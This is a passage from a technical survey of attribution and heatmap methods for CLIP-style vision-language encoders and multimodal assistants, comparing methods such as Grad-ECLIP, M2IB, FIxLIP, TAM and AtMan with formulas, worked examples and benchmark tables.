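Deletion and insertion tests can check how faithful the repaired maps are to CLIP's actual output. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) lists the areas under the ImageNet accuracy curves. CLIP Surgery, the method that finds objects best, has a better insertion score than MaskCLIP (0.383 against 0.334) but a worse deletion score (0.312 against 0.285, where lower is better). In a test on retrieving COCO photographs from captions, its deletion score of 0.179 was also slightly worse than the 0.171 for raw attention, which ignores the caption. Zhao and colleagues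 explain that CLIP Surgery gives nearly the same high value to the whole object, so the first deletions often miss the pixels that matter most.

### Whether CLIP relies on backgrounds

CLIP sometimes relies on the background, but this seems to explain only a small share of its mistakes on ordinary photographs. Agarwal and colleagues measured this reliance with Concept Cluster Importance (CCI), which tests the class token's score directly. CCI groups patches with similar vectors, blocks attention to one group at a time in every layer, and records how far the score falls. If the score is 0.30 and falls to 0.18 without the dog, to 0.27 without the grass and not at all without the sky, the three groups get weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. CCI had the best results in the ImageNet tests, at 0.181 for deletion and 0.418 for insertion, although it has some advantage because it works by removal, as the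 tests do.

To classify CLIP's errors, the researchers drew a CCI map for each wrong prediction and checked whether it overlapped more with the foreground or the background. They used a segmentation program to outline the foreground, and its outlines agreed closely with human annotations on ImageNet (overlap 0.93). For foreground errors, they used GPT-4o to check whether the predicted and correct classes look alike, as chimpanzees and siamangs do.

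| Dataset | Errors driven by the background | Foreground errors between similar classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 9.1% | 46.6% |
| CounterAnimals | 6.7% | 60.4% |

CounterAnimals is a set of animal photographs designed to expose reliance on backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the photographs in the easy half and 46.6% of those in the hard half. But backgrounds caused about the same share of the mistakes in each half, at 6.2% and 7.3%. The hard photographs must therefore be hard mostly for other reasons, such as unusual poses.

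These shares may understate CLIP's reliance on context. The segmentation program segmented other foreground objects along with the labelled one, so an error caused by a bucket beside a dog counts as a foreground error. The shares also leave out correct predictions, which can also depend on context. In one example, CLIP identified a water ouzel, a bird that lives along streams, from the surrounding water.

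Agarwal and colleagues then used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 classes in 20 different settings. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 24 points, and the background's share of errors rose to 15.6%. Some of the lost accuracy may come from flaws in the edited images, but the wrong answers often matched the new setting. For example, CLIP frequently predicted locomotives and bullet trains when other objects were placed on railway tracks.

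Shrinking the object within the picture had the largest effect, with the background accounting for 28% to 51% of errors across 18 versions of CLIP and similar models. After an eightfold reduction, an object that filled a 224-pixel image is only 28 pixels wide, less than two patches in ViT-B/16. A CCI map can hardly separate such an object from its surroundings, so the method may attribute some errors to the background just because the object is small.

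## Attributing a CLIP similarity score to image regions and words

Similarity maps compare CLIP's patch tokens with a text, but CLIP computes its score from the class token. Explaining the score therefore requires working backward from the cosine similarity between one image vector and one text vector. Most methods that do this produce a heatmap over the image, and some also score the words of the caption. Others score pairs of words and regions, because a match depends on both.

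### The gradient of a similarity

Write $\hat f$ and $\hat t$ for the image and text vectors scaled to length 1, so that the score is $s = \hat f\cdot\hat t$. Its gradient with respect to the image vector is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial f} = \frac{1}{\|f\|}\big(\hat t - s\,\hat f\big)$$

Suppose the image vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the text vector is (1, 0). The score is 0.6, and its gradient with respect to the image vector is (0.64, −0.48). A patch that adds a little of (1, 0) to the image vector raises the score, and one that adds a little of (0, 1) lowers it. A patch that adds more of (0.6, 0.8) doesn't affect the score, because it lengthens the vector without changing its direction.

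Unlike a class score, CLIP's cosine similarity doesn't depend on the length of the image vector, only on its direction. Its gradient therefore shows which patches would turn the image vector towards the text vector. If we split the image vector into contributions and multiply each by the gradient, the products add up to zero whatever the score, so a heatmap built this way is not a breakdown of the similarity.

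### Grad-ECLIP

Grad-ECLIP, the method that Zhao and colleagues introduced, starts from the residual connections. Let $o_\ell$ be the vector that attention adds to the class token in block $\ell$, and $z_0^{\text{CLS}}$ the class token's starting value. If the final normalization and projection are treated as one linear map $W$, and the feed-forward layers are left out, the image vector is a sum over the 12 blocks:

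$$f \approx W z_0^{\text{CLS}} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} W o_\ell$$

In the last block, the attention output is a weighted sum of the patches' value vectors, $o = \sum_i a_i v_i$. Grad-ECLIP replaces the score with a linear function of $o$ that has the same gradient. The weight of channel $c$ is then $w_c = \partial s/\partial o_c$, and a patch's heatmap value is

$$H_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\lambda_i\sum_c w_c\,v_{ic}\Big)$$

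As in Grad-CAM, gradients weight the channels of a feature map. Here the feature map consists of value vectors, and the gradient is taken where the class token receives them, so it doesn't vanish in the last block. If $\lambda_i$ were the attention weight $a_i$, the result would be the product of attention and gradient from Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method, applied to one block.

Zhao and colleagues found that CLIP's softmax puts nearly all the weight on a few patches, which made the map look much like raw attention. They therefore "loosen" the weights by rescaling the query-key matches to run from 0 to 1. For three patches with matches of 2, 4 and 10, the softmax weights are 0.0003, 0.0025 and 0.997, while the loosened weights are 0, 0.25 and 1. The middle patch then counts a quarter as much as the strongest one, although it contributed almost nothing to the class token.

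Grad-ECLIP also changes the model's calculation by running the attention layer with a single head instead of 12, because the maps with 12 heads highlighted some of the object's surroundings. Those surroundings may have contributed to CLIP's score. Zhao and colleagues criticize other methods for modifying CLIP's architecture, and this change is open to the same objection.

### How Grad-ECLIP performs

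The next table shows results for ViT-B/16. The deletion and insertion columns give the area under CLIP's accuracy curve on 50,000 ImageNet images, using heatmaps for the correct class. The other columns measure localization on images with outlined objects.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion | Pointing game | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
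| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.134 | 0.122 | 0.001 |
| Rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | −0.128 | 0.138 | 0.011 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 | 0.185 | 0.125 |
| M2IB | 0.363 | 0.335 | −0.028 | 0.264 | 0.147 |
| Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.025 | 0.471 | 0.089 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.049 | 0.404 | 0.248 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.070 | 0.576 | 0.347 |
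| Grad-ECLIP without $\lambda$ | 0.254 | 0.372 | 0.118 | 0.836 | 0.331 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 | 0.890 | 0.287 |

Grad-ECLIP clearly leads on deletion and the pointing game, but its insertion score is level with CLIP Surgery's, and CLIP Surgery covers more of the object. A negative value for insertion minus deletion doesn't mean that a method is worse than random order, because the test stops after half of the pixels, when even a random ranking could leave the deletion curve above the insertion curve. The comparison also has no random baseline.

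Most of the advantage comes from the gradient-weighted values. Even without spatial weights, the method beats all the others on insertion minus deletion. The loosened attention mainly removes noise around the object, which improves the pointing game score and reduces the overlap.

The derivation adds up contributions from all the blocks, but the image heatmaps work best with only the last one. In a test on retrieving COCO photographs from captions, the insertion score minus the deletion score fell from 0.033 with one block to −0.15 with all 12. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to noisier, less meaningful features in the lower blocks. Errors in the linear approximation may also contribute, because it covers more of the network for those blocks.

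They also ran a user study in which 34 people guessed which of two captions CLIP would score higher for an image. Participants were right 67.6% of the time without heatmaps and 80.0% with them. The reported p-value of 0.032 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same statistic would give about 0.07. Everyone saw the images with heatmaps second, after seeing more examples of CLIP's scores, so practice may account for part of the gain. The study did not include heatmaps from other methods.

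### gScoreCAM

gScoreCAM scores the image with parts of it hidden, rather than relying on gradients alone. It builds on Score-CAM, which enlarges each channel of a feature map to the size of the image, uses it as a mask, and weights the channel by the score of the masked image. One of CLIP's larger ResNets has 3,072 channels in its last layer, so Score-CAM takes 3,072 extra runs of the model to produce a single heatmap. *gScoreCAM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) cuts this to 300 by keeping only the channels with the largest average gradients.

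In the localization test, a heatmap counted as a hit if a box drawn around its main bright area had an overlap of at least 0.5 with the object's box. On COCO, gScoreCAM was right for 20.8% of objects, compared with 20.4% for Score-CAM and 11.6% for Grad-CAM. gScoreCAM took 7.4 seconds per map, while Score-CAM took 55.8.

Picking 300 channels at random still gave 18.6% accuracy, far above Grad-CAM, so most of gScoreCAM's improvement comes from scoring masked images rather than from how it chooses channels. gScoreCAM had no advantage on CLIP's ViT-B/32, where it scored 12.7% and Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method scored 12.8%.

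### M2IB

Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, hide information inside the network. Their method, M2IB, replaces the features $x$ at one layer with a mixture of the features and random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z = \lambda\odot x + \sigma(1-\lambda)\odot\epsilon$$

Here $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1 for each feature, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. A feature passes unchanged when $\lambda$ is 1 and is replaced entirely by noise when $\lambda$ is 0. For each image and caption, the program adjusts $\lambda$ to keep the image vector close to the text vector while letting through as little information as possible, and $\beta$ sets the balance between these two aims. Patches whose features are kept appear bright, and the same procedure in the text encoder scores the words.

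On 2,000 captioned web images, keeping only what M2IB highlighted lowered the similarity (multiplied by 100) by an average of 1.11, about the same as RISE (1.12) and less than Chefer and colleagues' method (1.63). Wang and colleagues also retrained CLIP on images with the highest-scoring regions removed. The loss on complete images rose by 10.6% when those regions were chosen using M2IB, compared with 7.7% using Chefer and colleagues' method. On chest X-rays, M2IB's overlap with the marked findings was 22.6%, only about one point better than Chefer and colleagues' method.

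M2IB did worse in Zhao and colleagues' tests, finishing behind the 2021 method on most faithfulness measures for ImageNet. The settings could explain this, since Wang and colleagues found that M2IB's maps change with the layer, $\beta$ and $\sigma$. They also found that the maps sometimes cover only a fraction of the relevant object.

### Scoring the words

The text encoder's last token gathers information from the words, as the class token does from patches. Grad-ECLIP can therefore score words with the same formula. Earlier blocks help here, and using the last eight blocks instead of one raised insertion minus deletion from −0.006 to 0.030 when words were removed from COCO captions. Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method scored 0.006, rollout −0.017 and M2IB −0.233.

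Zhao and colleagues then averaged the scores of the 1,000 most frequent words in the captions. Words that people rate as more concrete tended to be more important, and concreteness accounted for 32% of the variation in importance. Word frequency showed no obvious relationship with importance, but the team had to estimate frequency from a public collection of web text because OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data.

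Zhao and colleagues used 50 rendered scenes of simple objects to compare the image heatmap for a word with the outlines of the objects that word described. The cosine similarity was 0.67 for colours, 0.60 for shapes, 0.58 for materials, 0.46 for sizes and 0.28 for positions such as "left".

For 60 photographs, the heatmap of a two-word phrase was nearly the sum of the heatmaps of its words, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.98, even when one word didn't match the photograph. If a photograph contains a horse but no white horse, the heatmap for "white horse" still highlights the horse, and the score stays close to the score for "horse". A reader who sees only that heatmap could conclude that CLIP had found a white horse.

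### Why one heatmap cannot show the match

Suppose a photograph shows a black dog, and hiding the dog or the words "black dog" changes CLIP's score as follows:

| | Words visible | Words hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Dog visible | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Dog hidden | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The score rises only when the words and the dog are both present, so the whole increase comes from their interaction, which is 0.30 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20.

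An image heatmap based on removal would assign 0.20 to the dog, and a word heatmap would assign 0.20 to "black dog". With only one object and one phrase, it is easy to guess that they belong together. Suppose the photograph also has a white cat, the caption mentions it, and each correct pair adds 0.20 to the score. The image heatmap then has 0.20 for each animal, and the word heatmap has 0.20 for each phrase. A model that matched "black dog" with the cat and "white cat" with the dog would produce the same two heatmaps, so they don't show which phrase the model matched with which animal.

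Drawing a separate heatmap for the text "black dog" only partly solves this, because it explains the score of a different text. In the full caption, the text encoder combines those words with the others.

### Second-order attributions

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, divide the score among pairs directly. They start from the same four-part difference as in the dog example, with a black image $r_a$ and a text of padding tokens $r_b$ as the empty inputs:

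$$s(a,b) - s(r_a,b) - s(a,r_b) + s(r_a,r_b) = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}$$

The two encoders work separately until the final dot product, which makes each term easy to compute:

$$A_{ij} = (a-r_a)_i\Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}\,J^b_{kj}\Big)(b-r_b)_j$$

$J^a_{ki}$ is the average rate at which entry $k$ of the image vector changes with image feature $i$, along a straight path from the empty image to the real one. $J^b_{kj}$ is the equivalent for the text. An image feature and a text feature score highly as a pair if they move the two vectors in the same direction. Summing these scores over the features of each patch and each word gives one number per patch-word pair, and the numbers for a single word form a heatmap over the image.

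The numbers add up to the four-part difference, which equals the score only if empty inputs have a similarity of about zero. In the dog example, the difference is 0.20 and the score is 0.30. Moeller and colleagues start from the second-to-last layer of each encoder because starting from the pixels takes too much computation. At that layer, a patch's vector already contains information from other patches.

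For objects named in COCO captions, the method's highest-scoring patch for the object's name fell inside the object's box 79.0% of the time with OpenAI's ViT-B/16. A pairwise version of Grad-CAM reached 54.6%, and comparing the final word and patch vectors directly reached 21.4%. Removing patches in order of their scores gave an area of 16.3 under the similarity curve, compared with 20.5 for random order and 21.0 for pairwise Grad-CAM.

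Heatmaps that show only positive values tend to lose the information in negative ones. In photographs with two different objects, the score between a word and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases, while the score between a word and the other object was negative in 65.6%. A mismatch between a word and an object therefore often lowers CLIP's similarity score for the caption. The main exceptions were objects that usually appear together, as on tennis courts or in bathrooms. Such scenes accounted for about half of the localization failures that Moeller and colleagues examined.

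In *What does CLIP see per token?*, Khan and Lee (2026) return to comparing final vectors directly, which takes less computation. Their method, TCLIP, compares every word's final vector with every patch's, averages the results over 25 slightly shifted copies of the image, and suppresses low values. It reached 19.1% on the COCO box test with ViT-B/32, compared with 12.8% for Chefer and colleagues' method. It also scored 0.775 in the pointing game on ImageNet images. Khan and Lee call this the best result so far, but they omit Grad-ECLIP's 0.890 from their table. The comparison is also uneven because the older methods' figures match Zhao and colleagues' results for ViT-B/16, not ViT-B/32.

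It is unclear why TCLIP works so much better than the direct comparison in Moeller and colleagues' test. The shifted copies may help, and TCLIP's formula also omits CLIP's final normalization. But CLIP computes its score without using the final vectors of the patches or individual words, so TCLIP's grid doesn't show how the score arose.

### FIxLIP: interactions from masked pairs

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, measure interactions by hiding patches and words at random. Their method, FIxLIP, fits a simple formula to the scores $\nu(M)$ that CLIP produces when only the set $M$ is visible:

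$$\nu(M) \approx e_0 + \sum_{i\in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

In the dog example, the formula fits exactly with a constant of 0.10, zero for the dog and the words separately, and 0.20 for the pair. The formula also includes terms for pairs of patches and pairs of words, which Moeller and colleagues' method leaves out.

Each patch or word stays visible with probability $p$, independently of the rest. The resulting values are weighted Banzhaf interactions, which are related to Shapley values from game theory. A higher $p$ keeps the masked inputs closer to ordinary images and captions. Giving each patch or word its own value plus $p$ times its interactions reduces the formula to a heatmap. With $p = 0.5$, the dog and the words would each get 0.10, and the heatmap would again not show the link between them.

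Masking images and captions independently saves a lot of computation. CLIP encodes them separately, so 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions take 2,000 encoder runs but give a million scores. The number of interactions is still a problem, because 196 patches and 30 text tokens form 25,425 pairs. For larger inputs, FIxLIP first selects the most important patches and tokens, such as the top 72, and fits interactions only for pairs among them.

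Baniecki and colleagues tested whether explanations can tell objects apart by joining four ImageNet pictures into one and naming one to four of the objects in the text. The score is the share of the explanation that links words to their own pictures or counts against the wrong ones. Random explanations would score 0.25. These results are for ViT-B/32.

| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
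|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Moeller and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, $p = 0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The one-sided methods fall almost to chance because they cannot record which word goes with which picture, so this test checks the form of the explanation more than its quality. Moeller and colleagues' method does best with four objects, but FIxLIP better predicts how masking changes the score. FIxLIP has an advantage there because it learns from masked inputs like those in the masking test.

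Pairwise scores can also show that CLIP matched an image and text for the wrong reason. In one COCO photograph, the strongest interaction linked the word "doll" to an image patch containing the printed word "dollar".

The result can be hard to read when words are split into several tokens. BiomedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, splits "saddle embolus", a type of blood clot, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us", and FIxLIP scores each fragment separately. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues, 2026) uses a grammar parser to group such fragments, then hides or shows each group as a whole. On short captions, grouping raised the area between the insertion and deletion curves from 0.73 to 0.79, a small gain given how much the results varied between images. On captions of more than 30 words, separate tokens did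 slightly better. Rymarski and colleagues suggest that separate tokens capture CLIP's scattered responses to minor words. If the score does depend on those words, grouping makes the explanation easier to read but less faithful.

### SigLIP and attention pooling

SigLIP and its successor SigLIP-2 also score an image and a text by comparing two vectors, so the gradient of the similarity has the same meaning as in CLIP. But they replace the class token with attention pooling, in which a learned query, or probe, attends to the final patch tokens.

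*Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) points out that SigLIP's pooling attention cannot show which regions match a particular caption, because it uses the same probe for every image and every text. The robotics model in that paper uses the words of an instruction as queries instead, but the attention maps of different words were still nearly identical. Training constrained only the pooled result, so nothing forced each word to attend to its own object.

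Grad-ECLIP's formula for a single attention step still applies, with the probe's query replacing the class token's, because the pooling output is again a weighted sum of value vectors. The sum over all blocks does not apply, because no class token accumulates information in the earlier blocks. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) adapts Grad-ECLIP to SigLIP-2 in this way. It also adapts MaskCLIP by sending each patch through the pooling step alone, with an attention weight of 1, and comparing the result with the text.

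It is less certain that SigLIP needs the loosened attention. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* keeps it on the grounds that SigLIP-2's attention is also sparse, but *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026) reports that the highest attention weight is only about twice the median in SigLIP, compared with five times in CLIP. The two papers examine different versions of the model. The second also describes the SigLIP weights as class-token attention, although the released encoders have no class token, so the papers may have measured different layers.

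The pairwise methods need fewer changes. Moeller and colleagues' derivation requires only two differentiable encoders whose outputs are combined by a dot product, and FIxLIP requires only the scores of masked inputs. Baniecki and colleagues ran FIxLIP on both versions of SigLIP. With ViT-B/32 and four named objects, it scored 0.89 on SigLIP-2 and 0.85 on CLIP. The models also differ in training, so the gap cannot be attributed to the pooling.

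Some results labelled "SigLIP" don't involve this pooling. To test whether CLIP's loss function causes inverted heatmaps, *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) uses a ViT-B/32 labelled "SigLIP-B/32", which combines SigLIP's loss with CLIP's class token. This model can isolate the effect of the loss, but its heatmaps may not resemble those of the released SigLIP models.

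## Tracing a multimodal assistant's answer to image regions

CLIP produces one score for an image and a text, whereas a multimodal assistant computes each word of its answer from the image, the question and the preceding words. A heatmap for an assistant must therefore explain a particular word or phrase, and it should leave out what the assistant would have predicted from the text alone.

### Image tokens in a language model

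LLaVA-1.5, an open assistant that appears in many of these studies, uses CLIP's ViT-L/14 as its image encoder. A 336-pixel image gives 24 by 24 patch tokens. A small network, the connector, converts each one into an image token that the language model can process, and the question's tokens follow. The language model then scores every entry in its vocabulary, picks one (a word or part of a word), adds it to the list and repeats. For an image $I$ and a question $q$, the probability of the whole answer $y$ is

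$$p(y\mid I,q)=\prod_{t} p(y_t\mid I,q,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the part of the answer before token $t$. Each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Because the image tokens come before the question in LLaVA-1.5, their vectors are the same whatever the user asks. The question affects only what later tokens take from them.

In BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, the connector is a transformer that condenses the patches into a fixed number of image tokens. These tokens have no positions in the image, so making a heatmap also requires using the connector's attention to trace them back to patches.

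The first choice is which output to explain. If the answer is "The bird is white", the useful target is usually "white", but the target can also be the summed scores of a phrase or the full answer. Most methods that alter the image keep the original answer fixed and measure the probability of each of its tokens, because otherwise the model could answer the altered image with a different sentence.

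The second choice is how to account for what the model can predict from the text alone. Suppose "teeth" has a probability of 0.90 after "She is brushing her" when the image is visible, and 0.85 when it is masked. The image adds only 0.05, yet a rescaled heatmap for "teeth" would still have a bright red area. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, therefore report separate results for "sensitive" tokens, whose scores change by more than 0.2 when the whole image is masked.

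They also point out that comparing the full image with no image can miss an effect, because a word's probability may rise and then fall as regions appear. Their influence score restores regions in order of importance and adds up how far the probability at each step is above the minimum. If the probabilities over three steps are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, the score is 0 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, although the first and last values differ by only 0.1.

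### Cross-attention maps in ALBEF and BLIP

ALBEF (2021) and BLIP (2022) are earlier models that combine images and text through cross-attention, in which the text tokens supply the queries and the patch tokens supply the keys and values. Both can score how well an image and a text match. Let $A^h_{ji}$ be the attention weight from word $j$ to patch $i$ in head $h$, $N$ the number of patches and $y$ the matching score. Grad-CAM then gives one heatmap per word:

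$$\alpha^h_j=\frac1N\sum_{i}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^h_{ji}},\qquad L_{ji}=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h \alpha^h_j A^h_{ji}\Big)$$

Each head serves as a channel. Wall and colleagues explain that the tensors computed after this attention step have one row per text token and none per patch, so they cannot form a grid.

The choice of layer can again produce a blank map. If the matching score comes from the text's class token, the other words' attention in the last cross-attention layer cannot affect the score, so the gradients for that attention are zero. One remedy is to take the head weights from the class token's row and apply them to the chosen word's attention. The resulting map shows where the word attended in the heads that were important for the class token, which is not quite the same as the word's own effect on the score.

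In an example with BLIP, Wall and colleagues found that the maps differed substantially between words and between layers. They did not test which layer gives the most faithful map.

A matching score also explains how well a given text fits the image, not why a model produced that text. LLaVA has no matching module, so newer methods work inside the language model or treat it as a black box. (Chefer and colleagues' 2021 rules for mixed attention cover both designs.)

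### Attention sinks and relative attention

The simplest heatmap for an assistant shows the attention weights from the position that predicts a word to each image token. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025), a review of research from 2020 to early 2024, found that attention was the most common basis for explaining multimodal models and that evaluation was largely unsystematic.

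Visual attention sinks make these maps hard to read. A sink is an image token that receives a lot of attention even though its content is irrelevant to the question, much like the high-norm background patches in vision transformers. Such tokens can contribute much less to the output than their attention weights suggest.

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, reduce this problem by dividing the attention for the actual question $q$ by the attention for a generic request $q'$, "Write a general description of the image":

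$$A_{\text{rel}}(I,q)=\frac{A(I,q)}{A(I,q')}$$

Here $A$ is the attention from the position that predicts the answer's first token, averaged over heads in one layer. Suppose the question is about the text on a street sign. A sink that gets 0.20 for both this question and the generic request has a relative attention of 1, while the sign scores 3 if it gets 0.03 for the question and 0.01 for the generic request. But division can also inflate tiny values. A patch whose attention rises from 0.00005 to 0.0002 scores 4, more than the sign, although it received almost no attention.

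Another approach is to use only the heads that reliably find objects. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that a few "localization heads" mark the region a text refers to consistently across images. The selection starts with the heads that give the most total attention to the image, but that criterion alone would not exclude a head whose image attention all goes to a sink. The selected heads can locate objects without further training, but this does not show that the assistant's answer depends on them.

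### The right place and the wrong answer

Zhang and colleagues tested relative attention on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. For each question, they compared the attention inside the box around the correct text with the average for boxes of the same size elsewhere in the image. In most layers of all four open assistants, the correct box received significantly more attention. The result was similar whether or not the assistant answered correctly.

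Many wrong answers likely occurred because the assistant could not make out the details. Zhang and colleagues cropped the area around the correct text by hand, enlarged it and added it to the original input. "Small text" in the table covers less than 0.5% of the image. The last two columns include text of all sizes, with crops chosen by relative attention. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

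| Assistant | Small text, no crop | Small text, crop by hand | All text, no crop | All text, crop by relative attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4 | 70.0 | 47.8 | 55.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 21.8 | 69.6 | 33.5 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 75.6 | – | – |

The gains show that the attended region often contains the information needed for a correct answer, but they do not establish that the original wrong answer came from that region. A heatmap centred on the right sign is therefore poor evidence that the assistant read the sign correctly.

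Multiplying attention by its gradient raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy slightly more than relative attention did, to 56.1%, and this method needs no generic request.

### Gradients for each word

Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026), in *DEX-AR*, use gradients to discount the text both within a heatmap and between words. At every layer, their method applies the language model's output layer to the latest token's vector, which gives a provisional score for the chosen word. It then computes the gradient of that score with respect to the token's attention weights. Each head gets the weight

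$$w^{\ell,h}=\Big(\max_{i\in\text{image}}\nabla A^{\ell,h}_i-\max_{j\in\text{text}}\nabla A^{\ell,h}_j\Big)^+$$

and the heatmap is the weighted sum of the image gradients over all heads and layers. A head that responds more strongly to text than to the image drops out.

To combine the heatmaps of all the words in an answer, the method weights each word by the same comparison, using the largest gradients in any head. For example, "dog" gets a weight of 0.5 if its maxima are 0.8 for the image and 0.3 for the text, while "as" gets a weight of zero if its maxima are 0.1 and 0.6.

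Bousselham and colleagues checked these word weights on constructed answers such as "I see a dog as well as a cat", where they knew which words named objects. The energy-based pointing game score rose from 45.0% to 92.5% with the word weights, and to 95.0% with both word and head weights.

The next table gives results for LLaVA-1.5. The perturbation column uses ImageNet images and measures how much worse the model gets at predicting the correct answer as the highest-scoring pixels are removed. The other columns use outlined objects from PASCAL VOC.

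| Method | Positive perturbation (higher is better) | Overlap with objects, % | Energy-based pointing game, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 2.17 | 19.1 | 16.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.43 | 28.9 | 19.3 |
| Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method | 2.06 | 21.0 | 17.1 |
| Attention times gradient | 1.94 | 24.2 | 26.6 |
| DEX-AR | 2.31 | 36.3 | 27.8 |

DEX-AR leads in every column. Raw attention comes second on perturbation and last on overlap, and the reverse is true of Grad-CAM. A method that outlines objects well can thus be poor at identifying the pixels an assistant needs. DEX-AR's lead also depends on the model. On PaliGemma, another open assistant, it scored 20.4% in the energy-based pointing game, against 27.0% for Grad-CAM.

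### Subtracting earlier words

In a caption that mentions a plate and then a fork, the heatmap for "fork" may also highlight the plate. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, found that related words commonly interfere with each other in this way. Their method, TAM, starts with an ordinary class activation map. It multiplies each image token's final vector $F_i$ by the output layer's weights $w_t$ for the word, and sets negative values to zero:

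$$A_{t,i}=\text{ReLU}(F_i\cdot w_t)$$

TAM then averages the maps of the earlier words, weighting each by its relevance to the current word, and subtracts this average $E$ after scaling it:

$$\bar A_t=\text{ReLU}(A_t-sE),\qquad s=\arg\min_s\sum_i(A_{t,i}-sE_i)^2$$

Suppose the map for "fork" has values of 6 on the fork, 4 on the plate and 1 on the table, and the average map has 2, 4 and 0. The best scale is $s=28/20=1.4$. Subtraction leaves 3.2 on the fork, nothing on the plate and 1 on the table. The full method then applies a filter that removes isolated bright cells.

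Li and colleagues tested TAM on COCO captions with Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open assistant. For nouns, they measured how much the heatmap overlapped the outlined objects. For words such as "the" and "is", which should highlight nothing, they measured how much of the image stayed below a threshold. They combined the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

| Method | Object words | Function words | Combined |
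|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 5.7 | 96.5 | 10.8 |
| Raw attention | 8.2 | 92.9 | 15.1 |
| AttnLRP | 9.9 | 52.4 | 16.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 19.5 | 62.8 | 29.8 |
| Class activation map | 21.2 | 51.9 | 30.1 |
| TAM | 27.4 | 68.4 | 39.1 |

The subtraction mainly improved results for function words. Alone, it raised the object score only to 22.4, while the filter alone raised it to 24.8. Part of the improvement in localization therefore comes from cleaning up the heatmap.

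Like maps from unused patch tokens in a class-token classifier, TAM relies on vectors that don't directly affect the prediction. An assistant predicts each word from the final vector at the latest position, but TAM builds its map from the final vectors at the image positions. When the image comes before the question, those vectors don't depend on the question either, so the initial map for "fork" is the same whatever the user asked. TAM's subtraction can also remove real evidence, such as a plate that made "fork" more likely.

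Li and colleagues state that their scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness. They consider removal tests unsuitable because altering the image can change the generated text, although keeping the answer fixed avoids this problem. *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026) has since used TAM to study descriptions of paintings and other art.

### Suppressing image tokens with AtMan

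Removal methods use the assistant's real output. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *ATMAN*, reduce the attention paid to one image token at a time, in every head and layer, and record how much harder the target word becomes to predict. Since neighbouring patches often contain the same evidence, they also suppress similar tokens. If $s_{ik}$ is the cosine similarity between tokens $i$ and $k$, suppressing token $i$ changes the attention scores before the softmax to

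$$\tilde H_{jk}=(1-0.9\,s_{ik})\,H_{jk}\quad\text{when } s_{ik}\ge 0.7$$

and leaves the others alone. Token $i$ keeps a tenth of its score, and a token with a similarity of 0.8 keeps 28%. The heatmap value is the rise in the target's negative log probability. If the probability of "panda" falls from 0.60 to 0.15, the value is $\ln 4$, or about 1.4.

The multiplication doesn't always suppress a token. Attention scores can be negative before the softmax, and multiplying a score of −2 by 0.1 raises it to −0.2, which increases the token's attention. Deiseroth and colleagues found that masking tokens entirely gave worse results, but they judged their heatmaps by agreement with object outlines, which does not show which kind of suppression is more faithful.

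On 27,871 photographs, AtMan reached a mean average precision of 65.5% with the MAGMA assistant, compared with 60.5% for integrated gradients, 58.3% for Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method and 55.2% for Grad-CAM. The labelled objects covered 56% of the average image, so a random ranking should have a precision of about 56%. Grad-CAM was therefore no better than chance, and AtMan was moderately better.

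AtMan's main advantage is its low memory use, which is about the same as running the model normally. The gradient method needed more than twice as much. Explaining an image with 144 tokens took one to three seconds of computing time.

### Searching for sufficient and necessary regions

Chen and colleagues' method, EAGLE, removes parts of the image itself. It divides the image $V$ into about 64 irregular regions and looks for a set $S$ that is enough to produce the chosen words and whose absence prevents them:

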